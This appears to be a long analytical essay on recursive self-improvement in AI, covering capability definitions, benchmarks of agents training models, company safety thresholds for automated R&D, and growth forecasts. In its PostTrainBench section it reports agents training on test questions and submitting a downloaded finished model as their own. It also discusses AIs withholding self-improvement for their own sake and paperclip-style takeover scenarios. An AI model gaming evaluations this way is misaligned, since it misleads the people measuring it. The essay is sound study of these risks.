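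Suppose an archive wants 1,000 pages of parish registers transcribed, with at least 95% of the pages free of errors. System A alone gets 40% of the pages right, however long it runs, so it builds a successor, System B. Compute is measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour).

| Step | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A collects examples and writes a training program | 6 | 12 |
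| The program trains B | 20 | 160 |
| A tests B and fixes faults | 4 | 8 |
| B transcribes 1,000 pages | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **190** |

The job is within A's capability if the budget is 48 hours and 200 GPU-hours, but not if the archive needs the pages in 24 hours or can pay for only 100 GPU-hours.

In the example, the job was within A's 48-hour capability before B existed, so building B added nothing at that budget. But with B built, a second batch of 1,000 pages takes only 10 hours and 10 GPU-hours. A can now do the job within 24 hours, which it could not do before. This improves A's capability only as long as A can use B. A gains nothing if the archive keeps B as its transcriber but stops using A.

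For the employment test, the natural budget is the training a human newcomer would get. If the archive gives new transcribers a month to learn, a machine could spend 30 hours of that month building B and then do the job.

The definition needs rules about what A starts with. If someone gives A a nearly finished handwriting reader, A deserves little credit for the result. A could also download a finished one, which would be much like buying more chips. Testers therefore have to list the starting materials and say which existing systems A may use.

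*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran trials with a budget and rules like these. Each trial gave an AI agent internet access, a benchmark, and a small language model that had only its initial training. The agent had 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor to improve the model's score on the benchmark, and it had to find its own data and write its own training program.

In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to write short Python functions. Opus 4.5 first tried to train it on about 203,000 examples, but the attempt timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. It then cut the number to 20,000, got a working model, and had time for a final attempt with 30,000. The Gemma model went from solving none of the test problems to 37.3% of them. The trial took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for Opus 4.5, plus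 about $28 for the processor at $3 an hour.

The full test combined four small models with seven benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| How the small models were prepared | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5% |
| No further training, but worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Trained by the companies that made them | 51.1% |

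A few worked examples produced most of the agent's apparent gain without any training, so much of that gain could have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a higher score of 32.9%, which Opus 4.8 reached in November within the same limits. Agents could also beat the companies on a narrow target. One trained Gemma 3 4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google had trained its version for many other things.

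Some agents broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading the company's finished model and submitting it as their own. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for such violations and gave any agent caught the untrained model's score. Without that check, the scores would partly measure how well agents can find test questions or finished models, rather than how well they can build a model themselves.

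In the trials, AI systems built other AI systems on a fixed budget, but these were small models, not successors that would speed up AI research. Opus 4.5 could write Python far better than the model it trained. At most, an agent gained a model that was cheaper to run for a narrow task.

### Whether people already have every future capability

If building a helper counts as a system's own capability, people might already seem to have every capability of every future AI, because they will have built it directly or indirectly. That definition would be useless, since it would make a person with a pencil as capable as a superintelligent machine.

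Setting a fixed budget of time and resources removes most of the problem. About 70 years passed between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and GPT-6 Astra. In 1956, humanity was therefore capable of producing Astra's abilities with a budget of 70 years and a large share of the world's engineers, but not with a budget of one year. One person with a desk and a salary was never capable of it. The 70-year claim is true, but nobody would normally make it, because we learn almost nothing from it about what people could do in 1956.

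The definition of "can" should also require A to succeed reliably when somebody tries it out, as with Nilsson's test. Otherwise, a program that printed random numbers would qualify, because it could in principle print the parameters of a brilliant model. Suppose A's attempts to build B succeed 30% of the time, independently of each other, and A can tell which ones worked. A is unreliable with a budget for one attempt, but its chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, with a budget for three, and to about 97% with a budget for ten.

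A weaker version of the problem remains for long budgets. If A can build B in a month and B can build C in another month, C's abilities count as part of A's three-month capability, and nobody can find out what they are without running the whole chain. For safety testing, a sensible budget is the time until the next test. A company that tests its models every three months needs to know what a model could build in that time, and an afternoon's trial is poor evidence of that.

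### Whether the successor serves its builder

If system A builds a successor, B, A does not acquire B's abilities, and they are useful to A only if B serves A's goals. Similarly, a mother who raises a surgeon has not learned to operate, and she can't count on the surgeon to operate whenever she asks. A more capable B might not serve A's goals, which could give A a reason not to build it.

The law professor Salib (2023) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals the way smarter-than-human AIs threaten people. An AI that understood this would often refuse to improve itself even if it could.

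*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) turns a similar idea into an economic model. It is based on a standard thought experiment in which a powerful AI with the single, harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips takes all the world's resources. Gans assumes that the strong can take everything from the weak, that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it.

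The paperclip AI then has the same problem with the AIs it builds that people have with it. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will become stronger, take all the resources and use them to gain more power. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 100 paperclips on its own, 150 with the help of a research AI, and none once a power-seeking AI had taken over. It would build the research AI, because it could still withhold resources from that AI, and leave the power-seeking AI switched off. Gans concludes that under these assumptions the paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off.

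The model depends heavily on the assumption that only a specialist AI can discover ways to gain power. A research AI that worked on better AI systems might well discover them too. Gans also notes that the result fails if an AI could make itself more powerful and commit its later self to its original goals, because it would then no longer have a reason to hold back. Gans does not claim to know whether an AI could do this.

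The risk of misalignment gives little reason to prefer the narrow view. In a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib points out that an AI takes this risk whether it creates a successor or edits its own code, since the result may not share its goals and would then not want to change back. The forum post argues that hard self-improvement carries no such risk because the AI modifies itself and keeps its goals, but that is true only because the post defines hard self-improvement as keeping them.

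It is unclear how much reluctance would slow self-improvement. Salib said on Lawfare's podcast that he expects recursive self-improvement to be less dangerous if AIs can see its risks before they can carry it out. Otherwise, an AI could build its successor before it saw any reason to hesitate. Some improvements, such as running the same program faster, also carry little risk for the AI. The decision may not be the AI's, either. The agents in the PostTrainBench trials, for example, trained other models because researchers told them to. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect any unwillingness to improve AI, among people or AIs, to be local and temporary, because companies and armed forces have strong incentives to continue.

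The budget definition already allows for disobedience, because if B refuses to transcribe the registers, the job does not get done and is not within A's capability. But people outside the archive may need a broader measure that counts a dangerous B whether or not it obeys A, just as a laboratory is responsible for a virus that escapes. For that purpose, testers should ask what A could create within the budget, as well as what it could get done. Successors can also be too obedient, and Ord warns that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

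### Whether the builder can check its work

A may be able to build B without being able to tell what it has built. Majumdar proves that no computer program can always determine correctly, from an agent's description, whether the agent is an AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Rice showed in 1953 that no program can correctly answer a given question about what a program does for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Majumdar concludes that schemes for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an AI certifying that it, or its modified successor, is generally intelligent.

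That conclusion applies only if A must certify B in this way before handing over to it, using a method that would never be wrong about any agent. Few developers work like that. Companies judge their new models by experiment, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its new versions. A tester who fixes a finite list of tasks and a time limit can run B on all of them. The theorem also applies to every computable method of certification, including those that people design, so it is no reason to think that an AI would be worse than its developers at checking a successor.

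Testing can also miss rare failures. Majumdar shows that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible mix of tasks, since a small share of unseen tasks may be enough to make it fail. If B fails on one task in 1,000, a test of 500 random tasks has a 61% chance of finding no failures (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Checking therefore takes time, which should count toward the total. Suppose the archive allowed no more than one faulty page in 1,000. To be 95% confident that B met that standard, A would have to check about 3,000 of B's pages against known answers without finding an error. At 100 pages an hour, B would need another 30 hours to produce them, so the job would take about 70 hours instead of 40. It would no longer be within A's 48-hour capability, even though B might be as good as before.

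Whether A edits itself or builds something new does matter for proving safety. Yampolskiy notes that a safety proof applies only to a particular piece of code, so someone has to prove safety again after every change. He suspects that this would be easier for slightly modified code than for a completely new program. If so, a series of small edits could be safer than a new design with the same abilities, provided somebody checked every edit.

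### Whether there is a "self" to improve

So far A has been a single system that decides to build B and then does so. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that this misdescribes how AI would come to improve AI. AI R&D consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, progress speeds up, which helps to automate the rest. Improvement is then recursive across the R&D process as a whole, not inside any one system. Drexler argues that AI agents that transform themselves have "no natural role" in this process, which might produce them but doesn't need them.

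Self-driving cars, for example, could each learn separately from their own journeys, but a company does better to pool the data from all its cars, train an upgrade centrally, test it and send it out. Every car improves, though it would be odd to say that any of them had improved itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that recursive improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure, without one AI rewriting itself. Bales and colleagues note that the path can be quite indirect, since a more intelligent system might give human engineers ideas for improving a different system that is better at designing AI.

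Drexler's argument supports counting a successor's capabilities as the system's own, though it weighs against the word "self". On his account, developing a capability means building a system that provides it, and the builder need not change. He sees no deep difference between a program that learns a skill and one that builds another program with that skill. The budget definition implies the same.

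Part of Drexler's picture has held up well. The agents in the PostTrainBench trials did not change while they trained other models, and companies still release models as fixed versions. This separation lets people test a finished B before anyone relies on it. His expectation that many specialised services would do the work looks less accurate. Rank and colleagues used general-purpose agents that searched the web, wrote the code, ran the training and fixed the errors themselves. Anthropic uses one family of models to write code, review it and run experiments. General agents have fit quite naturally into AI R&D, even though they don't transform themselves.

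When many systems and people share the work, testers can still apply the budget definition by treating the whole arrangement as A, but they have to say whether the people are part of it. Yampolskiy calls improvement by a mixed team of people and AI "indirect", and does not think it is really self-improvement while the people stay the same. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the goals, so for now the self-improving system there is the company, with Claude doing a growing share of its work.

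## Whether passing the employment test implies the ability to self-improve

To pass the employment test, a machine must be able to do people's jobs, and improving AI is one of those jobs. If AI systems could do the work that people still do at companies like Anthropic, those companies could improve their AI without people. So a machine that passed the test would probably be able to improve itself, though this depends on how the tester applies the test.

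### Good's argument in terms of jobs

I. J. Good's 1965 argument has the same structure. Good, as quoted in Toby Ord's paper for Forethought, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

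The same argument works with jobs in place of intellectual activities:

1. AI research is a job that people do for pay.
2. A system that passes the employment test can do this job competently.
3. People in this job make AI more capable by finding better methods, not only by gathering data or buying chips.
4. A system that builds a more capable successor, and can use it, has improved itself.

Therefore, a system that passes the employment test can improve itself.

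This version assumes a much less capable machine than Good's, since it only has to be competent, not better than everyone. It also reaches a weaker conclusion, that the machine could improve itself, without establishing how far or how fast.

### Where the argument can fail

A system that is useless at AI research could pass an employment test that requires only "most" jobs. Suppose a system can do every job on a list of 1,500 except AI researcher. It would score 99.9% and easily meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Passing the test implies the ability to self-improve only if the test requires every job or specifically requires AI research.

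In practice, a system that could do the other jobs on the list but not AI research would be strange. AI research consists largely of programming, statistics, running experiments and writing up results, and other jobs on the list need all of these. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected their own job to be one of the last that machines could do, but their field is now among the first affected. A July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), noted that the question of how to adapt to AI "has been hitting our community first".

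Ordinary competence may also not be enough. If AI advanced mainly through rare, brilliant ideas, a system as good as an average researcher might do the job for years and improve nothing important. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A system that did only this routine work would still find better methods, so it would count as self-improving. But its gains might be small, and they could run out if the next large step needed an idea it couldn't produce.

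A system that can improve itself may never do so. Its owner could employ it as a bookkeeper, keep its parameters and training code out of its reach, and forbid it to work on AI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people at OpenAI still decide whether to develop or deploy a system, and the company paused some training work after a security incident. The argument is about ability, so such restrictions don't refute it, but they matter to anyone who wants to predict what will happen after a machine passes the test.

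Finally, AI researchers need chips for their experiments, so a fair test would give the machine a researcher's share of the company's computers. On a single laptop, the same machine could improve itself much less, but a human researcher could also make much less progress that way. The conclusion should therefore include the condition "given a researcher's usual resources". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey meant to compare the value of those resources with that of AI help. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

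### Self-improvement without passing the test

Being able to self-improve doesn't imply passing the employment test. A system that was excellent at AI research but couldn't fit a roof or counsel a married couple would fail Nilsson's test and could still improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrites its own scaffold, although it couldn't do most jobs.

Such a specialist might eventually pass by building successors that can do the other jobs. If it could build a system that does accountancy competently within the time a human trainee gets, then it can already do accountancy under the budget definition. This argument works better for desk jobs than for roofing, which also requires a robot. But it suggests that AI research differs from the other jobs on the list, because a machine that can do it may be able to gain the ability to do many of the others.

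### Testing for one job

It makes sense for anyone worried about acceleration to skip the list and test only for the job of AI researcher, as forecasters and AI companies increasingly do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones of this kind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

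Like Nilsson's, these definitions leave the judgement to an employer, but they compare extreme cases. A company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still get much better results from using both. Reaching either milestone therefore wouldn't show that the remaining employees had nothing to contribute.

OpenAI names its goals after jobs. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reports that the current system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

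OpenAI's later figures show that this is still far from reliable work. By October, its agents could complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An intern who failed about two-thirds of day-long assignments could still be useful, as long as someone else chose the assignments and noticed the failures.

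### Thresholds for automated AI R&D

The safety frameworks of the largest AI companies contain a similar test. Some of their thresholds describe the work of research staff, and others describe the speed of progress. These are the versions that the companies published in 2025, in paraphrase:

| Company | Threshold based on staff | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a highly capable, mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 ("High") | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months ("Critical") |
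| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year ("dramatic acceleration") |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's "Critical" level also has a staff-based version, which is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

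The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds in the middle column are employment tests for one job. Testers could give a model a junior researcher's assignments and see whether anyone has to step in. They could do this before the model affected the company's progress, early enough for the result to be a useful warning. OpenAI's "High" level is easier to reach, because an assistant can be very useful without replacing anybody. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level but GPT-6.2 Sol has not, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

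Thresholds based on speed measure what people are worried about, but a company may notice that it has crossed one only after months of fast progress. They also don't measure who did the work, so a company could cross one with people still in charge of every project, as Anthropic may have done. After METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

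Both could be right, so a company needs both kinds of threshold. A threshold based on staff could miss a company where people with AI assistants make progress at a dangerous speed, while one based on speed could miss a model that can replace the researchers but has not yet done so.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several measurements of how much of its development work its Claude models do:

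| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May) |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1× (2024) | 8× (April to June) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May) |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April) |
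| How often Claude's choice of next step beat a researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) |

Most of these numbers need caution. Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A Claude model judged which coding sessions had succeeded. The result for the training program is harder to dismiss, because the new program had to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But people set the goal and decided how to measure it.

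The comparison of next steps comes closest to testing judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. Claude's suggestion won 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, Claude would win about 42% of the time (0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 20%).

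In the most ambitious trial, a team of Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

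METR's review is more independent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

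Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. But even if the answers were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

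overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 80% of the work 12 times as fast, all of the work gets done 3.75 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the work would get done only five times as fast. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR's estimate has problems too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, because it might speed up competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR more than they should.

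People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, decide which results to believe, and decide when to abandon an approach. Claude does much of a researcher's work but could not yet hold the job alone.

### Experiments designed by models and by experts

Choosing good experiments is a large part of the judgement that people still contribute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding, using eight research tasks on topics such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model being tested describes experiments in words, and a second model, the same in every trial, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each trial allows 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

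For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 20 hours of computing time and the model used 10, the score is 2.

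Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It used less than half the computing time of the best experts, and an average trial cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Better experiments have much the same effect as more chips, so this kind of skill would let a system improve itself with limited compute. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results grew more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the models were improving faster in how quickly they matched experts than in how far they surpassed them.

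The models still had weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the result doesn't show that people are still ahead at invention. Good researchers apparently don't need a new component when they have a fixed problem and 40 hours of computing.

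Before each trial, people had done an important part of the research by choosing the problem and defining what counted as success. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the model had to work out its own measure of progress. The score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model competed against had been able to see their scores. Still, researchers at AI companies rarely get a problem with a reliable scoring method.

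### Agents that edit their own instructions and code

TasteVal measures how well a model improves something else, while *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edit themselves. It compared three methods on six games. One method keeps a growing playbook of advice, another rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and scaffold, and the third, HyperAgents, uses an improver program to change the agent's code. The underlying language model stayed the same. After each game, the agent received feedback and could change itself before the next one.

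In 16 of the 18 combinations of game and method, the agents did better on new examples of the same game at the same difficulty. In a combat game, HyperAgents' score rose from 0.60 to 1.43. But the gains didn't always carry over to harder examples or other games. In 8 of the 18 combinations, the agents did worse when they replayed earlier examples.

None of the 915 changes the agents kept affected their procedure for improving. HyperAgents could edit its improver but didn't, so this was self-improvement without recursion. Xu and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment with the combat game and explicitly invited the agent to change the improver. It did, and reached 1.33, compared with 1.21 when the improver was fixed. This is some evidence that recursion helps, but it comes from one game. People had also written the games, the feedback and the rules for choosing between versions, so the agents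 never had to decide what to get better at.

### Why self-improvement need not run away

An agent can therefore improve itself without any explosion. Ord's paper for Forethought works out what an explosion would require. Economists often model the process with the equation

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

where *A* is the system's capability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is less than 1, because good ideas get harder to find, growth is slower than that. If *r* is more than 1, capability reaches infinity at a particular date. Nobody expects this literally, but it would mean that growth gets faster and faster until something stops it.

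Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous. In reality, each new system takes time to design, train and test before it can start work on the next. He calls this the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit before it, so generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they don't, capability will still be finite at that date, however much each generation gains.

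A model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 shows the difference. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they can double in two years. The faster researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The last column adds a floor of three months, which is about how long it now takes to train a new model:

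| Doubling | Speed | Month reached with no floor | Month reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4× | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16× | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32× | 46.5 | 48 |
| 9 | 512× | 47.9 | 60 |

With no floor, speed becomes infinite at month 48. The floor limits growth to sixteenfold a year from month 45 onwards, and speed would later level off as the designs approached physical limits. Growth could also stop much earlier. If the generations brought gains of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time, the system would never get more than about 46% better than it was at the start.

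Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, but steady sixteenfold growth each year would still be extremely fast. He points out that AI research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of human progress into a year. He also warns that we can't tell from measurements over a limited period which kind of growth is under way. METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed is consistent with a further explosion, steady growth at the new speed, or a slowdown next year.

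### Forecasts for 2027 and reasons to doubt them

METR's report had a large effect on forecasts. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would pass most versions of the employment test that leave out manual jobs. The two forecasts are close together because Lifland and colleagues expect an AI researcher to speed up the development of everything else.

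They reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated the uncertainty. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also ran their own model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Several of these methods rely on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

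The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year it moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 it moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred in November. They were right to change their minds in response to the evidence, but a model that gave such a low probability to that acceleration may be wrong about 2027 too. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of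 such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Others doubt that current systems are on this path. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a sceptical review of Anthropic's measurements, collects the objections that writing code on request is far from managing a whole research programme, that shortages of data and compute could stand in the way, and that a company selling coding agents has an interest in making them sound revolutionary. METR's review partly answers the last objection, since METR is independent and found a larger acceleration than Anthropic had publicly reported. But METR also found that AI works mainly as an assistant, so the objection about managing research remains.

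The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that systems such as AlphaEvolve improve parts of the process by which AI learns, but argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that keeps itself going. He compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of the parts of a cell but cannot assemble them into a living cell. Current AI also works towards objectives that people supply, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, major advances in AI that need new ideas will come from people.

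Klainerman's argument is a good reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since an explosion might well need new concepts. It is a weaker objection to the argument about jobs. Most AI researchers never produce anything like general relativity, but their employers still pay them to make models better. If a machine could do that work, it would improve itself, though perhaps only until the current approach could not be improved further.

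### Keeping people in the process

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, think that self-improving AI is the wrong goal. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. Developers would test and train models on the skills of a good collaborator, such as helping to identify a problem, designing an experiment jointly and explaining why it failed. The people and the AI would learn from each other.

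They argue that this would be faster than removing people from the process, because people and AI are good at different things, and safer, because people could notice when the research was heading somewhere harmful. Anthropic's experience so far supports the claim about speed, since most of its acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant.

The advantage may not last. If AI becomes better than people at every part of the research, each human decision will slow the work down, as code review already does at Anthropic. A company that kept people involved would then fall behind one that didn't, so the safety benefit would depend on all the leading companies accepting the delay. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal would therefore give people more chances to shape self-improving AI, but wouldn't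 prevent it.
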